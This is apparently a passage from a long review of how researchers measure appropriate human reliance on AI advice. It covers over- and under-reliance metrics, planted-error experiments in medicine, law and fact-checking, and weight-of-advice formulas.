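Researchers usually define over-reliance as following wrong advice and under-reliance as failing to follow correct advice, but they count these in incompatible ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people relied on AI appropriately. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched after seeing its advice. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither agreement nor switching shows whether reliance was appropriate, because neither takes account of who was right.

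The older convention counts every wrong final answer as over-reliance if the AI also got the item wrong. By this count, Group E over-relies on 94% of the AI's errors and Group S on 55%. But unassisted people also "over-rely" on 40% of them, even though they never saw the AI's answers and got those 80 items wrong on their own.

An alternative, which Raees and Papangelis trace to Schemmer and colleagues (2023), uses only cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of people with a wrong first answer and correct advice who adopt the advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of people with a correct first answer and wrong advice who keep their answer. Group E scores 90% and 10%, and Group S scores 75% and 75%. On yes-or-no items, these measures are r and 1 − w, so they add up to 100% for anyone who echoes the AI. The two measures are more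 useful together than alone because a sum above 100% means the person can tell good advice from bad.

The choice of convention can change the conclusion about a real system. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial with 5,264 assisted diagnoses. The AI displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of them, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it in 93 (77.5%). Only 12 of those 93 diagnoses had changed from right to wrong. The other 81 had already been wrong without assistance, so the match rate alone would overstate automation bias.

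*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identifies a deeper problem with counting over- and under-reliance by whether the AI was right. Group E, for example, would raise its accuracy from 79% to 80% if it adopted every AI answer. Yet the counts would suggest that it already relies on the AI too much, because in its disagreements with the AI it makes 108 errors by accepting wrong answers and only 22 by rejecting right ones.

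Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often people go with the AI from how well they choose when to do so. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person ends with the AI's answer, which is 90% for Group E and 57% for Group S. The right level is the one a rational person would reach with the same information. If the items gave no clue about who was right in a disagreement, a rational person would always follow the AI, and Group E would be relying on it slightly too little. If careful reading always revealed who was right, a rational person would follow the AI in 220 of the 340 disagreements, or 65%, and get 920 items right, and Group E would be relying on it far too much. Whether 90% is too high or too low therefore depends on how much a person could have worked out from the items.

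The separation also suggests what to fix. If careful reading always settles the matter, someone who followed the AI as often as Group E did, but on the best possible items, would get 834 items right. So of the 130 correct answers Group E loses, 86 are due to its reliance level and 44 to following the AI on the wrong items. Group S loses 85, of which 25 are due to its reliance level and 60 to following the AI on the wrong items. Telling Group S to change how much it trusts the AI would achieve little, but giving it better evidence about individual items might help a good deal.

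### When nearly every answer is "yes"

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) compared assisted reviewers with both unassisted reviewers and the AI. When people do not respond to a lawsuit over a debt, the court can decide against them by default, but its staff must first check that the creditor's documents meet a list of legal requirements. The AI searched the documents, recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each requirement and cited the passages it relied on. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without these recommendations. Each group completed 204 case reviews, and each review covered seven requirements. The study treated the majority answer of three research assistants, who had annotated the cases independently, as correct.

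Assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took about a quarter less time. On six of the seven requirements, they were also more accurate than the AI alone, although Worledge and colleagues did not show this advantage to be statistically significant. In the table, the last column gives the accuracy of an imaginary reviewer who marks every requirement as satisfied without opening the papers, calculated from the number of defects in the cases:

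| Requirement | Unassisted | Assisted | AI alone | Always "satisfied" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date of last payment and time limit | 78% | 88% | 87% | 84% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 93% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 91% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% | 97% |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 100% |
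| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Request consistent with complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 91% |
| Average | 88% | 94% | 93% | 94% |

An imaginary reviewer who marked every requirement as free of defects would be as accurate as the assisted students, because only 89 of the 1,428 requirements had a defect. When almost every correct answer is the same, accuracy mostly measures how rarely people raise false alarms, and high agreement between a person and an AI is nearly inevitable.

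The defect counts are more informative. Unassisted students found 67 of the 89 defects and assisted students found 75, while the number of requirements they wrongly rejected fell from roughly 140 to 75. The assistance therefore improved the review, mainly by preventing false alarms. More than half of the additional defects came from a single requirement, the consistency of the request with the complaint, where the number of defects found rose from 11 of 18 to 17. The number found fell from 13 of 19 to 12 on another requirement, the debtor's address.

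Worledge and colleagues also split the results by whether the AI was right. They counted over-reliance when an assisted student followed a wrong recommendation on a requirement that an unassisted student had reviewed correctly. They counted useful reliance when an assisted student agreed with a correct recommendation on a requirement that an unassisted student had gotten wrong. Assisted students caught most of the AI's mistakes, but they generally made somewhat more errors on those items than unassisted students did. They gained more from correct recommendations than they lost from wrong ones. Based on the accuracies above, the AI was wrong on only about 100 of the 1,428 requirements, so the losses on any one requirement amount to a few cases.

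### When the AI's errors fall on one case

*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which students assisted by an AI diagnosed cases more accurately than both unassisted students and the AI itself. The trial randomly assigned 68 medical students to diagnose three written cases either with ordinary resources such as web search, or first with those resources and then with ChatGPT-4o. Every assisted student entered the same prompt, but the model's answers varied between students. The assisted students' main diagnosis was right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the control group and 71.6% for the model's top suggestion.

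As only three cases were involved, it is worth looking at where the model was wrong. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Case 2 | Cases 1 and 3 | All cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control group right | 19 of 34 | 14 of 68 | 33 of 102 |
| Assisted group right | 18 of 34 | 61 of 68 | 79 of 102 |
| Model right | 6 of 34 | 67 of 68 | 73 of 102 |

The model made 28 of its 29 errors on case 2, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. The students' overall advantage over the model comes entirely from this case. On the other two cases, they did slightly worse than they would have by copying the model.

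Case 2 is also where consulting the model made the students less accurate. Before consulting it, 25 of the 34 students in the assisted group had the right diagnosis, and afterwards only 18 did. The model often suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a disease that begins in childhood. One student had chosen this diagnosis beforehand, and 13 chose it afterwards. Students can thus outperform an AI on the same items where it makes them less accurate, if they knew enough beforehand and didn't abandon all of it.

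The estimated harm depends heavily on which of two baselines is used. The assisted group lost seven correct diagnoses compared with its own first answers but finished only one behind the control group. The assisted group seems to have started out stronger by chance, with 25 correct diagnoses to the control group's 19. The randomized comparison is normally safer, but with 34 students per group it is too noisy to be conclusive. Some assisted students switched to one particular wrong diagnosis that nobody in the control group gave, which is hard to explain without the model's influence.

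Roemer and colleagues put over-reliance at 8 of the 29 instances where the model was wrong (28%), and under-reliance at 8 of 73 (11%). The over-reliance count probably includes only students who gave up a correct answer because of the model, since 13 students gave juvenile idiopathic arthritis as their final diagnosis. By subtraction, students gave a correct final diagnosis in 14 of the 29 instances. Two of these students had asked the model about the age limit for juvenile arthritis and then kept their original answer.

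These students clearly did more than repeat the model's answers. But almost all the evidence that they add something to the model comes from one disease that most of them already recognised, and a fourth case could have reversed the comparison with the model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also found no significant difference between assisted physicians and the AI alone, but the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.45 to 3.44, so a large advantage for either remains possible.

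### Good advice left unused

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an influential early trial, found the opposite pattern. The trial randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through up to six difficult cases using conventional resources, either alone or with GPT-4. Graders who did not know which physicians had used GPT-4 scored the written reasoning, including the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, with an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

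Physicians who had copied GPT-4's answers would have scored far above 76%, so these physicians were not copying answers of that quality. That hardly makes them a valuable independent check, because they also failed to use information that would have improved their work. However, the physicians wrote their own prompts, while the 92% came from a prompt that the researchers had refined, so the answers the physicians saw may have been worse. When participants converse freely with the AI, the four-cell table therefore has to use the output that each person saw.

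*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) avoided this complication by showing physicians fixed suggestions from GPT-5. Ninety-seven participants, most of them kidney specialists, named up to three possible diagnoses per case. They included the correct diagnosis in 57.5% of assisted evaluations and 37.2% of unassisted ones, compared with 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. When their first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, participants corrected their answer in 85 of 178 instances. Like Group S, these physicians could outperform unassisted colleagues without copying every suggestion, but they rejected too many correct suggestions to match the model.

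Bentegeac and colleagues also report that only 1 of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. This may overstate how well people resisted wrong suggestions, because the 69 seem to be all the initially correct answers in the assisted arm, including those where GPT-5 was also right and could not have misled anyone. The denominator should include only the initially correct answers that were followed by a wrong suggestion, and there could be far fewer of these.

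Clinicians can accept most of an AI's advice and still be good at telling when it is right. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 image assessments, then accepted its diagnosis in 395 (79%) of those cases. The AI was right in 379 of the 395 and wrong in 16. Clinicians rejected its diagnosis in the other 104 cases, and their final diagnosis was correct in 33. In the remaining 71, the clinician was wrong and the AI may have been right or wrong. If the AI was right in all 71, clinicians accepted 84% of its correct diagnoses and 33% of its wrong ones. If it was wrong in all 71, they accepted 100% of its correct diagnoses and 13% of its wrong ones. In either case, they accepted correct advice far more often than wrong advice, although the 79% acceptance rate alone might have looked like deference.

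### Are the AI's errors just the harder items?

An AI may tend to fail on difficult items, where people would do badly even without its advice. Low human accuracy on the items the AI gets wrong would then reflect difficulty rather than deference.

Items that the AI gets wrong are often harder for unassisted people too. In the fact-checking experiments of *Human-AI Complementarity*, unassisted raters were right on 71.3% of the items that the AI got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. Raters who saw the search results and evidence that the AI had selected, but not its judgment, scored 79.3% and 64.0%. About 10 points of this 15-point gap existed without assistance, and the rest arose because the evidence helped more on the items that the AI got right. Someone who saw only the assisted figures might wrongly attribute the whole gap to misleading evidence.

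This is why the comparison needs unassisted people on the same items. If the AI's output is fixed before anyone sees it, the items it gets wrong are the same in both arms. Their difficulty lowers accuracy in both arms, and random assignment makes comparing the arms on these items as fair as comparing them on all items. This fails if people converse with the AI, because a poor prompt may cause a wrong answer. The items the AI got wrong would then partly be those that weaker users handled, and the unassisted arm would have no equivalent group.

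Difficult items cause a subtler problem when researchers classify people by their first answers. Suppose someone guesses at random on 100 yes-or-no items and later guesses again. About 50 of the first guesses will be right, and about 25 of those will become wrong the second time, even without an AI. Some reversals in real studies probably also happen by chance. In the ear study, 46 initially correct diagnoses became wrong after the clinicians saw the AI's output, but in 33 of these cases the AI had agreed with the initial diagnosis, so its diagnosis is very unlikely to have caused the change.

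A count of changed answers does not by itself measure harm. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that an AI's answers and cited sources helped 46 dermatology physicians correct 110 errors in 736 decisions, while 23 correct answers became wrong. Attributing all 23 to false reliance would require knowing that the AI was wrong each time and that the physicians would otherwise have kept their answers.

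Even a good unassisted arm does not fully answer the objection. It shows how much the AI's wrong answers harmed people on the items where they occurred, but those may also be the items where people are least sure and most willing to take any advice. Group S resists wrong answers in 75% of disagreements, a rate that might have been higher if the AI had been wrong on easier items and lower if it had been wrong on harder ones. To isolate how people respond to wrong advice, an experimenter has to vary the AI's answer while keeping the item the same.

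## Planting wrong suggestions to see whether people follow them

An experimenter can write the AI's suggestions in advance and show different people different suggestions for the same item. For example, half of the people reading a scan might see "benign" and the other half "malignant", with the same image and the same screen. If the experimenter assigns the suggestions at random, any difference between the two groups' verdicts beyond what chance would produce comes from the suggestion. A wrong suggestion inserted this way is called a planted error.

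### What the comparison estimates

Write H1(a) for the verdict a person would give if the AI's output were a. Causal independence means that H1(a) is the same for every a. The experiment again has to compare averages over many verdicts:

effect of the suggestion = P(H1 correct | right suggestion) − P(H1 correct | wrong suggestion)

If this differs from zero by more than chance, the AI's output determined at least some of the verdicts.

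Accuracy does not show how many people adopted the planted answer, because someone can reject a wrong suggestion and still make a different mistake when an item has several possible answers. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, therefore counted automation bias only when a resident's category or management plan matched the AI's wrong one. A match can also be a coincidence. If 45% of people give the planted answer after seeing it and 15% give it without seeing it, the suggestion accounts for only 30 of the 45 percentage points.

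The experimenter needs items whose correct answers are well established, since otherwise a planted "error" may turn out to be right. For each item, they prepare a right and a wrong suggestion of similar length, detail and confidence, so that people cannot spot the errors by their style. Each participant sees the wrong suggestion for a few items chosen at random. The selection differs between participants, so that every item appears with both suggestions. At the end, the experimenter asks participants whether they suspected anything, then tells them which suggestions were wrong and where they came from.

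### Radiologists and a purported AI

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps guide patient follow-up. A purported AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The group sizes in the table come from an RSNA press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and the last column is calculated from the one before it.

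| Experience | Readers | Correct when suggestion right | Correct when suggestion wrong | Wrong suggestions adopted, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 75.2% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 54.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the average inexperienced reader rated between two and three of the 12 mammograms correctly, and the average very experienced reader between five and six. Inexperienced readers were also the most swayed by suggestions of a category that was too high, averaging 4.0 on Dratsch and colleagues' measure of bias, compared with 2.4 and 1.2 for the other two groups.

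The inexperienced readers adopted about 80% of the right suggestions and may have adopted nearly 80% of the wrong ones. At that upper limit, their agreement would be almost no evidence that a suggestion was right. The true figure for wrong suggestions is probably somewhat lower, because some of the readers' wrong ratings may have been their own mistakes. By Goldman's formula, however, agreement from a very experienced reader would raise the chance that one of the last 40 suggestions was right from 70% to at least 78%.

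The comparison is between 12 mammograms and other mammograms, so unless the experimenters rotated the wrong suggestions among the images, some of the gap may reflect how hard those 12 were to read. That is unlikely to explain most of a 60-point drop.

### Why some people should see no AI

A gap between right and wrong advice adds together the benefit of the right advice and the harm of the wrong advice. Let R be accuracy with a right suggestion, N with no suggestion and W with a wrong one. Then

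R − W = (R − N) + (N − W)

Two invented groups of reviewers can have the same gap for very different reasons:

| | Right suggestion (R) | No suggestion (N) | Wrong suggestion (W) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledgeable reviewers | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Novices | 90% | 55% | 50% |

The gap is 40 points in both rows. Compared with working alone, wrong suggestions lower the knowledgeable reviewers' scores by 30 points but the novices' by only 5, because the novices knew little to begin with. Hiding a wrong suggestion would therefore help the knowledgeable reviewers much more. Researchers can tell the two groups apart only if the study includes an arm without AI. The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* were closer to the knowledgeable reviewers, since they lost more from wrong advice than they gained from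 correct advice. Dratsch and colleagues' readers saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so nobody can tell how much of their 60-point gap came from wrong suggestions and how much from correct ones.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without an AI. Where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it was 19 both times. An analyst who saw only the assisted readings might blame the AI for the 11 of 30 in which very experienced readers suspected something, although they were suspicious just as often without it. With 30 readings per group, these figures are rough, and equal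 totals can hide individual ratings that changed in opposite directions.

### Physicians trained to question the AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial that Qazi and colleagues published in 2026, tested whether physicians trained to use AI would follow planted errors. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half, chosen at random, received the model's recommendations unaltered, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

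The trial scored physicians on diagnostic reasoning. According to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for three plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, their top diagnosis and up to three sensible next steps. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each came from. The mean score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set.

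That is a raw gap of 11.6 points, but the trial's reported effect is 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The larger figure is an adjusted difference, a statistical model's estimate of what the gap would have been if the groups had been comparable. With only 22 physicians in each group, one group can easily be stronger by chance. If the physicians who received the flawed set would have scored 2.4 points higher than the others on the same advice, errors that lowered their scores by 14.0 points would leave a gap of 11.6. The adjustment could be off if the model is wrong, but the interval also contains the raw gap, so the main conclusion does not depend on the adjustment.

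Both figures understate the effect of a planted error, because they average over all six cases and only three were flawed. If the errors affected only those three, the adjusted loss there was about 28 points. The raw scores then imply a mean of about 62% on the flawed cases, with a standard deviation of roughly 35 points, compared with 20 in the other group. One would expect such a wide spread if some physicians followed an error and others caught it or never looked at ChatGPT's answer. NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors didn't affect the participants who never consulted it, those who did lost around 40 points per flawed case.

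These calculations assume that an error in one case did not affect the physician's work on other cases. A physician who caught an error might have stopped consulting ChatGPT and so lost its good advice as well.

The trial had no arm without AI, so it does not show that physicians given partly wrong ChatGPT suggestions did worse than they would have done alone. It also had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may have reduced the effect of ChatGPT's errors even though it did not eliminate it. Sánchez (2026) reviewed both this trial and the mammography experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?* He concluded that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

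Qazi's group followed this one with a trial of nudges, small changes in how information appears that leave people free to choose. Physicians again judge six cases with a language model's recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. One group also receives a two-part nudge, which anchors them on the model's baseline accuracy and marks each recommendation with a colour-coded confidence signal. The trial compares the groups to measure how much the nudge reduces acceptance of wrong recommendations.

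Lower acceptance of wrong recommendations would not be enough to call the nudge a success, because a warning that made physicians distrust every recommendation would have the same effect and would also lead them to reject good advice. If the colours reliably marked the planted errors, a physician could also score well by following them without thinking about the patient. The tool would then be better, but the score would not be evidence of more independent judgment.

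### Giving up "I don't know"

Most experiments with planted errors do not record whether people who are unsure decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in which this was the main outcome. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always leave a question blank or write that they did not know. The researchers chose questions that the language model Step 3.5 Flash almost always got wrong, so they did not have to invent errors.

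In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the model declined 6%. The live model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so a replication replaced it with three recorded answers per question, drawn at random. In the replication, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, and people who could consult the recorded answers declined 3%.

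The last three experiments also varied the stakes. Half of the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining. In the final experiment the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question, with these results per 100 questions (the wrong answers are calculated by subtraction):

| | Right | Declined | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
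| No AI, no stakes | 27 | 35 | 38 |
| AI, no stakes | 7 | 1 | 92 |
| No AI, stakes | 27 | 39 | 34 |
| AI, stakes | 14 | 7 | 79 |

Without stakes, the number of right answers fell by about 20 in every 100. Many participants must have given up an answer that they knew or could have worked out, because the number would not have fallen if the AI had only led people to guess on questions they would otherwise have declined to answer.

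One or two of the 18 recorded answers were in fact acceptable under Marcoccia and colleagues' scoring key. For example, one named green as the turtle's colour, which the key lists as acceptable. Someone who copied every suggestion would therefore have scored between 6% and 11%. Without stakes, participants with access to the recorded answers scored about the same, between 7% and 11% in the last three experiments. They were also much more confident, with the average rising from 30 to 76 on a scale of 100 in the one experiment that measured it.

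Financial stakes reduced reliance on the AI slightly. When people who could choose whether to consult the AI were reminded of the stakes before each question, they consulted it for 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 and declined 8% of questions instead of 2%. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would have less effect on how often people declined when they had the AI, but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments. Under the payment rule, the remaining reliance would have increased the average participant's loss over six questions in the final experiment from about 4 cents without the AI to 39 cents with it.

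These experiments compare no advice with wrong advice, whereas Qazi and colleagues compared right advice with wrong. No group of participants saw mostly correct answers, so it remains unknown whether "I don't know" responses would disappear as completely with a reliable AI, when that would often be welcome. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop cannot be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but participants could not have known that in advance. Whether they could reasonably have trusted the AI is also a separate question from whether it influenced them.

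### What makes people catch the errors

Beck and colleagues varied the circumstances in which participants saw planted errors. Their experiment with greenhouse-gas figures was a Wizard of Oz study, in which people secretly produced the output that participants thought came from a machine. Each participant checked ten tables. The suggestions on the first three were either all right or all wrong. Everyone then checked the same seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong. Only these seven tables counted towards the results.

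Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the other half, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for other characteristics. Because the extra typing reduced rejections, an acceptance rate partly measures how inconvenient it is to disagree with the AI.

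Neither the AI's early record nor pay made a noticeable difference. People who first saw three wrong suggestions treated the remaining seven much like people who first saw three right ones. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants did not improve accuracy. Money did help in the film experiments, but there every answer earned or lost something, while most of Beck and colleagues' participants could expect no bonus. The film questions also allowed people to decline, and Beck and colleagues' task required an understanding of the reporting rules, which a bonus could not provide.

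Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance best. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants completed a survey about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI less favourably caught more errors and were more accurate, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. Researchers can't randomly assign attitudes, so sceptics may have differed in other ways that made them better checkers.

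Sceptics' advantage also depends on how many errors the experimenters planted. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 30% of correct suggestions, while a trusting reviewer catches 60% and wrongly rejects 20%. If four of seven suggestions are wrong, the sceptic is right 70% of the time and the trusting reviewer 69%. If only 5% are wrong, which is closer to most real work, the sceptic is still right 70% of the time, but the trusting reviewer is right 79% of the time.

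Beck and colleagues could not include a group without AI suggestions, so we don't know how often the same people would have misread the tables unaided.

### Are planted errors like real ones?

Experiments usually plant errors far more often than an AI worth using would make them. Errors made up 30% of the last 40 suggestions in the mammography experiment and half of the flawed set in Qazi and colleagues' first trial. People who notice that the AI is often wrong may become more careful, in which case the experiment understates how readily they would follow a rare error at work. But at a more realistic error rate, such as 2%, a reviewer would have to judge 1,000 items to encounter 20 errors.

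The AI's apparent record can shift the result in the opposite direction. Dratsch and colleagues' readers saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, which may have taught them to trust the system. The emissions experiment did not detect an effect of early accuracy, but this doesn't rule one out. Three screens may be too few to form an opinion, and someone who doesn't notice three errors learns nothing from them. A study could test this by randomizing the AI's accuracy over a longer series of early items and telling people after each item whether the AI was right.

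The type of error matters at least as much as the number. Beck and colleagues' participants caught most wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but missed most errors that broke the reporting rules. The same people would have seemed vigilant if tested only with wrong digits and credulous if tested only with rule errors. Gaps in their knowledge of the rules also led them to reject good advice. Only 21% properly judged the suggestion for one table, where recognising it as correct required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity.

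Real errors also tend to fall on hard items, unlike planted ones. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, gave seven language models the admission records of 158 patients with rare blood diseases. The models did worst on four diseases whose records contained few telling keywords, and they tended to do better on cases where the admitting physicians had also done better. In a second phase, 28 physicians diagnosed five cases each, first alone and then with ChatGPT-o1's suggestions. When the model's list omitted the right diagnosis, the physicians' accuracy often stayed the same or fell. Many of them had probably already misdiagnosed these cases on their own. An error planted on an easy case can lead someone to abandon a correct answer, so it may do more damage than a typical real error, although it should also be easier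 to catch.

Experimenters can make planted errors more realistic by copying real ones. Beck and colleagues modelled theirs on mistakes that language models had made with similar tables, and Marcoccia and colleagues used a model's recorded answers. An experimenter can go further by running a model many times on each item, keeping the items it gets right only some of the time, and randomly choosing which of its answers each participant sees.

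This also reduces the deception, since the suggestions come from a real AI. Besides causing discomfort, deception can make people distrustful. A physician who learns at the debriefing that an AI's advice was rigged may trust useful tools less afterwards. Online participants may carry their suspicion into the next study, and those recruited by Beck and colleagues had typically completed more than 500 earlier tasks. An organisation that routinely plants errors in live work to check its staff must also ensure that none reaches a patient or customer. Telling people beforehand that some suggestions are deliberately wrong avoids most of these problems, but the experiment then measures how well people check an AI after a warning they rarely get in ordinary work.

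## Telling anchoring apart from reasonable use of advice

Even when a planted error shows that an AI's suggestion changed someone's verdict, the person may have been reasonable to follow it. In the hypothetical planted-error example, knowledgeable reviewers gain 10 points of accuracy when the AI's suggestion is right and lose 30 when it is wrong, so they are more accurate with the AI than alone as long as fewer than a quarter of its suggestions are wrong. To identify anchoring, a researcher has to know how much weight the advice deserved.

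### How far a judgment moves

Psychologists who study advice-taking, among them Nigel Harvey and Ilan Fischer in the 1990s and later Ilan Yaniv, express the influence of advice on a numerical estimate as a fraction:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a person first estimates 40, the AI's estimate is 60, and the person settles on 55. The person has moved 15 of the 20 points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.75. The weight would be 0 if the person ignored the AI and 1 if they adopted its number.

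The fraction is unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice. If the advice is 60, a person who starts at 59 and ends at 57 has a weight of −2, and the weight is undefined for a person who starts at 60. Researchers often cap the weight at 0 and 1 or drop such cases, which excludes some where the person and the AI agreed from the start.

The fraction also includes changes that people would have made without the AI. Some would have revised 40 upwards on a second look. An experimenter can avoid this problem by randomizing the number that people see. If those who see 60 end at 55 on average and those who see 70 end at 62.5, the 10-point increase in advice raised final estimates by 7.5 points, which gives a weight of 0.75 that second thoughts cannot explain. This method does not require a first estimate.

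### How far it should move

Suppose the person's estimate and the AI's are both unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero. Write σₕ and σₐ for the standard deviations of the two errors and ρ for the correlation between them. If the person gives the advice a weight of w, the final error is (1 − w) times the person's error plus w times the AI's, and its variance is

(1 − w)²σₕ² + w²σₐ² + 2w(1 − w)ρσₕσₐ

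Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes this variance smallest:

w* = (σₕ² − ρσₕσₐ) / (σₕ² + σₐ² − 2ρσₕσₐ)

If the person's unaided errors have a standard deviation of 10, the AI's have a standard deviation of 5, and the two are independent, w* is 100/125, or 0.8. The person who moved from 40 to 55 would then have moved slightly too little. The table gives the best weight for AIs of different accuracy, with the person's standard deviation kept at 10.

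| AI's standard deviation | Best weight, independent errors | Resulting standard deviation | Best weight, errors correlated at 0.5 | Resulting standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 7.1 | 0.5 | 8.7 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The first row shows that copying the AI can be the best policy, even for a person with real skill. When the errors correlate at 0.5, the person's estimate is equivalent to the AI's estimate plus unrelated noise, so averaging the two only adds noise to the AI's estimate. At a correlation of 0.8, the best weight is 1.33. The person who started at 40 should then go past the AI's 60 to about 67, because the AI probably erred in the same direction as the person, only less. Shared textbooks or training material therefore lower the value of a person's own estimate without making the person less accurate.

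Small departures from the best weight reduce accuracy only slightly. If two estimates have independent errors with standard deviations of 10 and 5, any weight between 0.6 and 1 on the more accurate one gives a combined estimate with a standard deviation of 5.0 or less, against 4.5 at the optimum. A weight of 0.9 is too high, but not by enough to justify retraining someone.

People with the same average weight can also differ in accuracy, depending on how they use the advice from item to item. If everyone moves halfway towards the AI on every item, the typical error in this example is 5.6. If people instead copy the AI on a random half of the items and ignore it on the rest, the average weight is still 0.5 but the typical error is 7.9.

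Calculating w* requires first estimates, AI estimates and correct answers for many items. People making the judgments usually don't have this data, and someone who believes an AI is twice as accurate as it is may give it too much weight for coherent reasons. Excessive weight shows that the AI influenced the person too strongly, but not whether the cause was a mistaken belief about the AI or an influence the person wouldn't endorse.

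### A benchmark for choices

Weights make little sense when the answer is "benign" or "malignant" and nobody can move three quarters of the way. Guo and colleagues built their framework for this situation, in which a person ends with either their own first answer or the AI's. They compare the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the item and both answers and knows how often each source is right in such circumstances. Four average scores matter:

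- R₀, the rational baseline, is the score from always using the better of the two sources.
- R, the rational benchmark, is the score from choosing on each item whichever answer is more likely to be right.
- Rᵐ is the best score available to someone with the same reliance level as the real person.
- B is the real person's score.

The difference Δ = R − R₀ is the most that anyone could gain by combining the two sources instead of sticking to the better one. Guo and colleagues then split the person's shortfall into two parts:

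reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

These are the two parts of Group E's shortfall described earlier, now expressed as shares of Δ. In the most optimistic version of that 1,000-item example, careful reading always settled who was right. In the following invented case, the person has only a rough clue. The AI is better at judging blurry images, and people are better at judging sharp ones.

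| | Items | AI right | Person's first answer right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same answer | 500 | 480 | 480 |
| Different answers, blurry image | 300 | 250 | 50 |
| Different answers, sharp image | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 780 | 680 |

Always following the AI gives 780 correct answers, which is the baseline. A rational person would follow the AI on blurry images and their own judgment on sharp ones, and get 880 right. They would follow the AI in 300 of the 500 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 60%.

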